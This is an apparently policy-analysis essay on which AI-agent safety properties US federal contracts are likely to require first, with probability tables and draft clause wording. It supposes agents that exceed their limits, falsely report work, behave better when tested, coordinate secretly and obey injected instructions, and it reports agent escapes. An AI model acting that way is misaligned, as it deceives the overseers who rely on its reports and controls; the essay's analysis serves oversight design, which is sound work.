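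**A new statute.** Congress is fairly likely to order more work on AI agents, and there is about a 45 per cent chance that it tells an agency to write security terms for them by the end of 2028. But such a law would probably leave the details to DoD or the FAR Council, as Section 1513 did. If Congress enacted it in December 2027, they would have a year to write the terms and put them into contracts by the end of 2028, and neither body often works that fast.

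The five routes aren't independent, because a long delay at NIST or a firm White House decision against new requirements would hurt several at once. I therefore put the chance that at least one succeeds at 60 per cent, below the figure of about 76 per cent that independence would give, 1 − (0.6 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.9). The chance of a requirement that covers suppliers across the whole government is only around 10 per cent, since that would take a FAR rule, a statute or an OMB memorandum. The invoice firm is therefore more likely to meet its first rule on agents in one agency's authorization process, and the next agency it sells to could have a different rule.

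## Which safety properties become requirements early and which are left out

The invoice firm's first binding rule on agents will probably limit what its agent can reach. It probably won't require the agent to report its work honestly, although a false report could cost the finance office just as much. A safety property is more likely to become a requirement early if:

- an existing control or outcome already describes it, so an official can cite that instead of writing new text
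- the supplier can prove it with documents, logs or a simple test
- it belongs to the system under assessment, and not to another company's model or to the way an office uses the product
- it protects the buyer.

This selection can happen without anyone planning it, because contracting officers on a deadline copy existing text, assessors prefer evidence that other assessors would interpret the same way, and agencies spend their budgets on their own risks first.

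Officials also recommend existing security measures when the threat is new. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that attackers have been using AI agents to automate break-ins at federal agencies and elsewhere. CISA recommended measures such as prompt patching, multifactor authentication and least privilege. These made sense because the agents had made attacks faster and more numerous without changing the techniques, but they help less if an organization's own agent is the problem.

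The four conditions make a safety property more likely to become a requirement early, but they don't determine the outcome in any single case. A list of software components meets all four, yet suppliers never had to attach one to the attestation form. GSA's terms on truthful answers weren't based on an established control and had no agreed test, but they became compulsory because the president wanted them.

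### Counting identifiers in the October practices

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) marks many of its recommendations with identifiers from the Cybersecurity Framework. These identifiers allow a small test of the point about vocabulary. Practice 1, on technical controls, has ten items.

| Item | What the organization should do | Framework identifier |
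|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Limit an agent's access to what its task needs | PR.AA-05 |
| 1.2 | Use single-use infrastructure where possible, and keep agents to approved channels when they communicate | PR.IR-01 |
| 1.3 | Give agents instructions that state the task's scope and limits | None |
| 1.4 | Find and restrict ways for agents to persist, copy model weights or communicate without permission | ID.RA-05, PR.IR-01 |
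| 1.5 | Restrict and monitor network access | PR.IR-01 |
| 1.6 | Adopt a policy on how to respond to defined scenarios, and automate its enforcement | None |
| 1.7 | Build a way to stop agents quickly | RS.MI-01 |
| 1.8 | Expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often | ID.RA-05, ID.RA-06 |
| 1.9 | Have people and AI systems attack the controls before deployment | ID.IM-02 |
| 1.10 | Follow good engineering practice | PR.DS-01, PR.PS-06 |

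Eight of the ten items have an identifier. The two without one are clear task limits for agents and a policy for responding when agents misbehave. Practice 2, on preparing staff, adds three items. Severity criteria and drills have identifiers, but a channel for outsiders to report incidents does not. In total, ten of the thirteen items have identifiers.

The three exceptions fit the argument fairly well, since older security guidance had little reason to cover software that might disobey instructions. But thirteen items is a small sample, and the agencies set out to build on existing practice, so a high count of items based on older guidance was likely from the start. Two of the exceptions also cite SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to cyber incidents, so they too have some basis in older guidance.

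An item can also have an identifier and still be hard for an assessor to check. Item 1.8 has two identifiers, but it would be hard to verify that a company expected its agents to look for weaknesses. Item 1.3 has no identifier, yet an assessor could read the invoice agent's instructions in a few minutes. Item 1.3 doesn't cover whether the agent follows those instructions.

Some of the matches are also loose. Outcome PR.IR-01 is about protecting networks and computing environments from unauthorized access and use, but the agencies match it to item 1.2, which is partly meant to stop agents from coordinating with each other. A familiar identifier can make a recommendation easier to adopt, but a contracting officer who copied the Framework outcome into a contract without the text of item 1.2 would leave out the new part, which is about agents.

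### When the agent is the source of the incident

The October document distinguishes cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target, from control incidents, in which an AI agent causes the incident by getting around its operator's limits without being told to.

An agent that breaks into another company's server without being told to causes both a control incident and, for the server's owner, a cybersecurity incident. But an agent can cause a control incident without attacking any computer. NIST, NSA and CISA give the examples of unauthorized payments, messages to outsiders and machine movements.

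Earlier federal work concentrated on AI as the target. SecurityWeek reported that a CISA exercise on AI incidents covered events that threatened the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, any system it enabled or created, or the information on those systems. In May 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) still linked the working definition shared by NIST's work and a CISA playbook to cases where AI is the "victim or target". The October definition, five months later, departed from that focus.

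Existing duties to report incidents use older wording. Three texts matter most for a federal supplier:

- The federal information-security statute defines an incident as something that jeopardizes information or a system without lawful authority, or that violates the law, security policies or acceptable-use policies.
- DoD's clause on covered defence information defines a cyber incident as actions taken through computer networks that compromise a system or its information, or that may harm either. The contractor must report one that affects covered information, the system that holds it, or support that DoD considers operationally critical.
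- GSA's AI clause requires notice within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause itself, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

None of these definitions requires a human attacker, so an agent's actions can fall within them. The table applies their wording to four hypothetical events, though a lawyer could contest several of the entries.

| Event | Control incident? | Incident under the statute? | Reportable to DoD? | Reportable under GSA's 72-hour rule? |
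|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice agent finds a forgotten password and opens personnel files | Yes | Yes | Only if it affects covered information or systems | Only if it breaches the clause |
| It approves a payment despite a rule against doing so | Yes | Probably, if the rule is a security or acceptable-use policy | Probably not | Probably not |
| It skips forty invoices and reports that it read them all | Arguable | Doubtful | Probably not | Doubtful |
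| During the supplier's own tests, it breaks into a stranger's website | Yes | Yes, with the website as the target | Probably not | Probably not |

The statute covers the most, because its second half includes violations of policy. But it governs agencies' security programs, so a supplier must report only if a contract or the agency's procedures require it. Whether the contract clauses apply depends on whose data or system the agent affects. GSA's other reporting duty, the seven-day notice, covers changes to a model, so it wouldn't apply to an unchanged agent that misbehaves once.

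An agency could close most of this gap with one sentence requiring the supplier to report any significant action by the agent that exceeds its written limits, whatever the cause. That wording would cover an agent that a fraudster had hijacked, which the October definition treats as acting on instructions. It would also make item 1.3 more useful, because the supplier would first have to write the limits down.

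The meaning of "significant" would still cause arguments. NIST, NSA and CISA list severity scores for control incidents as future work, and until those scores exist, each contract would need its own threshold. For the finance office, the threshold could be any payment, any message sent outside the agency, or any access to a file that the task doesn't need. The three agencies also define a near-miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Reports of near-misses would give earlier warning, but a small supplier might have to investigate hundreds of blocked attempts, so a monthly count would make more sense than a separate notice for each one.

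### Sorting the properties

The last column gives the chance that the first binding rule on agents would include an enforceable duty on each property, assuming one of the routes to such a rule succeeds by the end of 2028. These estimates are the author's judgment.

| Property | Group | Text an agency could use now | Main weakness | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access | Early | AC-6 and item 1.1 | It is hard to say how much access a flexible agent needs | 95% |
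| Separate identity | Early | FIPS 200's rule on tracing actions to users | Credential standards still need work for agents | 90% |
| Logging | Early | GSA's rule on recorded actions | A supplier may record little | 90% |
| Data handling | Early | GSA's rules on use and deletion | It is hard to prove that every copy is gone | 80% |
| Shutdown | Early | Item 1.7 | Stopping one process may leave others running | 65% |
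| Adversarial testing | Uncertain | Item 1.9 and NIST's draft attack taxonomy | No agreed pass mark | 45% |
| Notice of weakened guardrails | Uncertain | GSA's seven-day notice | The supplier has to detect the change first | 40% |
| Harm to outsiders | Probably left out | Practice 8, on affected parties | The buyer pays and someone else benefits | 15% |
| Honest reporting | Probably left out | GSA's "reasonable efforts" on factual answers | No accepted test of an agent's account of its own work | 10% |
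| Failures among many agents | Probably left out | Items 1.2 and 1.4, on communication | The agents may belong to different systems | 10% |
| Behaviour that changes under evaluation | Probably left out | None | A passed test may not predict real use | 5% |

Security staff already do most of the work needed for the early requirements when they handle other software. At NIST's workshop on AI incidents in May, Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, advised companies to prepare by cataloguing the accounts and keys that software uses, mapping where data flows and deciding in advance what they can isolate. An assessor could ask to see all three. Saul also advised documenting how a system fails, including what gradual deterioration looks like. An agency could require that document too, but having it wouldn't make failures rare.

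GSA's final clause contains a rule on logging for agents. According to Zava, the supplier must provide a summary of the agent's recorded intermediate actions, the models it sent tasks to, the sources it retrieved and human reviewers' access. The agency must be able to get this summary and an administrative audit trail through a documented software interface. The clause states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

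That disclaimer is the clearest textual support for the selection argument, because GSA made the record compulsory but expressly left out whether it reveals why the agent acted. The duty also applies only to the extent that the system performs and records these functions, so a supplier that records less may owe less. If a required capability doesn't exist when the contract begins, the supplier can offer a temporary substitute and make its best efforts to build the required one.

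Someone also has to read the logs. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. The October practices caution against relying on AI monitors alone. A rule that only requires a supplier to keep logs would not solve that problem, which is why it would be easy to satisfy.

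GSA's deletion rule requires a supplier, when a contract ends, to permanently delete government data and custom developments, including fine-tuned model weights, embeddings (numerical representations of text), indexes, caches and backups, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. The supplier must also document the deletion. Although this duty is new and specific to AI, agencies can already impose it because it resembles older rules on data and produces a document that someone can check against a list.

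Shutdown is slightly less certain to become an early requirement. GSA has a legal right to suspend a system at any time, but somebody must still be able to stop the agent. An assessor could start the invoice agent on a batch of 200 invoices, order it to stop and time how long it takes until no new entries appear. The assessor would also have to check for scheduled tasks and other agents that the invoice agent had started. The October practices recommend that executives take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project, after staff have explained the risks. A signature on a restart decision is easy to check, but it is weak evidence that the executive considered the risks carefully.

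Agencies could soon require suppliers to run adversarial tests on their agents, but a requirement to pass those tests is much harder to write. A firm that sells an invoice-processing agent might hide 100 malicious instructions in test invoices and find that the agent obeys four. That 4 per cent failure rate may be acceptable if the agent only drafts entries for a clerk to review. It is harder to accept if the agent releases payments, because a fraudster could send 100 invoices and expect a few to succeed. A pass mark has to depend on the agent's access and on who checks its work, so one number for all suppliers would be wrong for many of them.

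Trusted testers are also scarce. Johnson describes critics who think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known nonprofits and research organizations for outside testing, and who ask why the companies don't use established security firms. Those firms have more experience with break-ins, but they too are fairly new to agents that pursue the wrong goal without an attacker. Agencies would need testers who can check for both.

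The duty to give notice of weakened guardrails is already in force in GSA's contracts, but other agencies may not copy it. Zava points out that the seven days run from when the supplier identifies the change, so the notice isn't an advance warning. The final clause keeps the March draft's 30-day and 15-day periods for trying a replacement model, again subject to "reasonable efforts". But if another company controls the old model's retirement, the supplier only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to offer access once it can. The thirty-person firm could meet all its duties and still give the finance office almost no time to test the replacement.

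GSA's terms on truthfulness come close to requiring an agent to report honestly on its own work, but they don't require it. An agent could answer factual questions well and still claim to have done work it hadn't.

Part of the difficulty is statistical. Suppose the invoice agent falsely reports having read one invoice in every 1,000. The firm's set of 200 test invoices would reveal this only about 18 per cent of the time:

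1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one false report, the firm would need about 3,000 invoices:

ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994

That is practical for invoices, because the database records which files the agent opened and software can compare that record with the agent's own list. Honest reporting can therefore be measured in narrow tasks that leave an independent record. It is much harder to measure when an agent researches a market and reports that it found no serious risks, because no log shows whether that is true. An agency could require the narrow check today. The figure in the table is low because we doubt officials will think to ask for a check that no standard control describes.

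**Behaviour that changes under evaluation.** The arithmetic above assumes the agent behaves the same way in a test as in real work. An agent that can recognize a test might report honestly only during the test, and then a larger sample would repeat the misleading result. Security assessments rely on the same assumption, which is reasonable for a firewall because a firewall doesn't distinguish an assessor's traffic from an intruder's.

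No control covers whether an AI system behaves better when it detects a test, so a contracting officer would have nothing to cite. GSA's clause helps a little by letting the government test a system in the same configuration its staff use. Unannounced checks on real work would help more. For example, a finance office could have a clerk redo 100 of the invoices an agent processed last month. But this would measure the agent's errors in normal use, not whether it behaves differently when tested.

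**Failures among many agents.** NIST plans an overlay for systems with several agents, so this property may be more likely to become a requirement early than the table suggests. But NIST describes all the overlays as protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability. The overlays could easily include limits on which agents may communicate, as item 1.2 does. Johnson notes that the October practices also ask testers to look for places where agents could leave notes for each other and cooperate in secret.

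Agents can also cause failures together without exchanging secret messages. Suppose a vendor's billing agent resends any invoice that the finance office appears to have missed, and the office's agent treats each copy as a new invoice. The office pays twice, even though both agents follow their instructions, keep good logs and stay within their permissions. The vendor's agent lies outside the assessment boundary, and even an assessor who tested both agents would probably pass them if each was tested alone.

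**Harm to outsiders.** The incidents of summer 2026 hurt organizations that had bought nothing from the AI companies involved. According to Johnson, many of those companies' researchers say hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, argues that the October practices leave victims dangerously exposed. That seems right about legal protection, since victims can't enforce a voluntary document. But the agencies did address victims. They included coordination with affected parties among the ten practices, and in another item they ask companies to accept reports from those parties.

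The best objection to the claim that buyers protect only themselves is that a government isn't an ordinary buyer. White House policy already requires agencies to test AI that seriously affects people's rights or safety, and SP 800-53 includes privacy controls that protect members of the public. But those controls took fifteen years to enter the main catalog. Most of the summer's victims had no connection to the government, and an agency that buys an invoice agent has little reason to pay for their safety unless Congress or the White House tells it to.

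### Passwords and the risk of easy checks

Password rules show that a property that is easy to check can make a poor requirement. In 2003 Bill Burr, a manager at NIST, drafted password advice that NIST published the next year in SP 800-63. Under that guidance, a password counted as stronger if the rules forced users to mix capitals, digits and symbols. Burr had little data on the passwords people chose. Organizations commonly combined such rules with forced changes every few months, and many users responded by changing "Password1!" to "Password2!".

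NIST reversed its position in June 2017. Its new guidelines advised against both composition rules and routine changes, and told organizations to compare new passwords with lists of common and stolen ones. Burr publicly regretted much of the earlier advice. Mandates took far longer to change:

- The payment card industry's security standard, which reaches shops through their contracts with banks, required changes at least every 90 days until March 2024, almost seven years after the reversal. The edition that followed keeps the rule for accounts with only a password, unless the company continually analyses their security.
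- Revision 2 of SP 800-171 requires contractors to enforce a minimum password complexity, though it lets them decide how much. NIST published that revision in 2020, three years after it had advised against such rules elsewhere. Because DoD froze its contractors on Revision 2, the requirement still bound them in December 2026, nine and a half years after the reversal.

Contracts alone don't explain the delay, because NIST's own documents conflicted with each other. The case shows why a convenient measure lasts. Anyone can confirm that a system requires a symbol in passwords, and the check fits existing vocabulary, but the presence of a symbol turned out to be a poor measure of whether a thief could guess the password. The case doesn't show how many break-ins the old rules caused.

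Guidance on AI agents could repeat this. A requirement that a person approve every action would be attractive because software can record each approval. But if a clerk has to approve 400 actions a day, they may approve most of them without really checking, and suppliers, assessors and auditors could still be counting those approvals ten years later.

### Three replies

Defenders of early security rules can answer that those rules make later ones possible. An agency needs a log to check the invoice agent's reports, and separate logins to tell which of five agents misbehaved. This argument is largely right and supports starting with identity, access and logging. But it assumes that agencies will use the records, and their slow progress on continuous monitoring gives reason to doubt that.

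A second reply is that NIST can revise an overlay without rewriting SP 800-53 or going through a rulemaking. That makes overlays more flexible than regulations, but only if NIST has the staff and the binding instrument covers the new edition. Revisions can also be slow. According to Nelson, the first edition of SP 800-61 came out in 2004, Revision 2 in 2012 and Revision 3 in 2025. A thirteen-year gap would be far too long for agents, whose underlying models can change several times a year. NIST now lists another update to SP 800-61 as future work, after a workshop report that covered harm from malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks.

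The most serious objection to behavioural requirements is that a premature test could do the same damage as the password rules. If an agency published 200 invoices and demanded 98 per cent honest reports, developers could train agents to pass the test on those particular invoices. The score would reassure the agency, though it might not reflect how honestly the agents report on other work. Assessors would build a business around the test, and replacing it would be expensive.

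OpenAI admits that the science isn't ready. Its September 2026 paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A full safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries. Developers benefit from flexible standards, but it is hard to see why a company would understate its ability to prove its models safe.

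This is a good argument against setting pass marks for behaviour in 2027, but a weak one against measuring it. An agency can require a supplier to count false reports and disclose the number before deciding what number is acceptable. After two years the agency would have data from real contracts, which Burr did not have.

### Drafting requirements that can change

A contract clause is easier to revise if it states the lasting purpose and leaves the current method to an annex. For example, "Passwords must contain a symbol and expire after 90 days" writes the method into the clause itself. If the clause instead reads "The supplier must prevent attackers from guessing passwords, using a method in Annex A," the agency can replace the annex when the evidence changes. The annex needs a date and a version number, because a supplier can't estimate the cost of complying with whatever NIST publishes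 next.

For the invoice firm, such a clause could read:

> The supplier must be able to trace every payment entry to the agent or person that made it. The January 2028 edition of Annex A lists accepted methods. The supplier may use another method if it shows that the method protects at least as well. Annex A expires on 31 December 2029 unless the agency renews or replaces it. If the agency replaces it, the supplier may follow either edition for twelve months. Each month, the supplier must compare the agent's completion reports with the invoice database's log and tell the agency how many do not match.

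The expiry date forces a review of the method. If the agency misses the deadline, only the list of methods lapses, and the duty to trace entries remains. Because suppliers can use an equal method, they can adopt a better credential before the agency updates its list. The twelve-month overlap gives assessors time to retrain, which was one of DoD's reasons for keeping Revision 2.

The firm and the agency may disagree about whether another method is equal, so the contract should name the official who decides. A new annex may also raise the firm's costs during a fixed-price contract, and the agency should expect to pay the increase. Large suppliers will find it easier to argue for their own methods than a thirty-person company will, so Annex A should always include at least one method that a small firm can buy ready-made.

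The monthly comparison has no pass mark. If the firm reported 3 mismatches in 1,000 invoices in the first month, the finance office could decide whether to have a clerk check more of the agent's work. The number is also a factual statement to the government from a firm that is billing it, so the firm could face a claim under the False Claims Act if it knowingly reported 3 mismatches when it had found 30.
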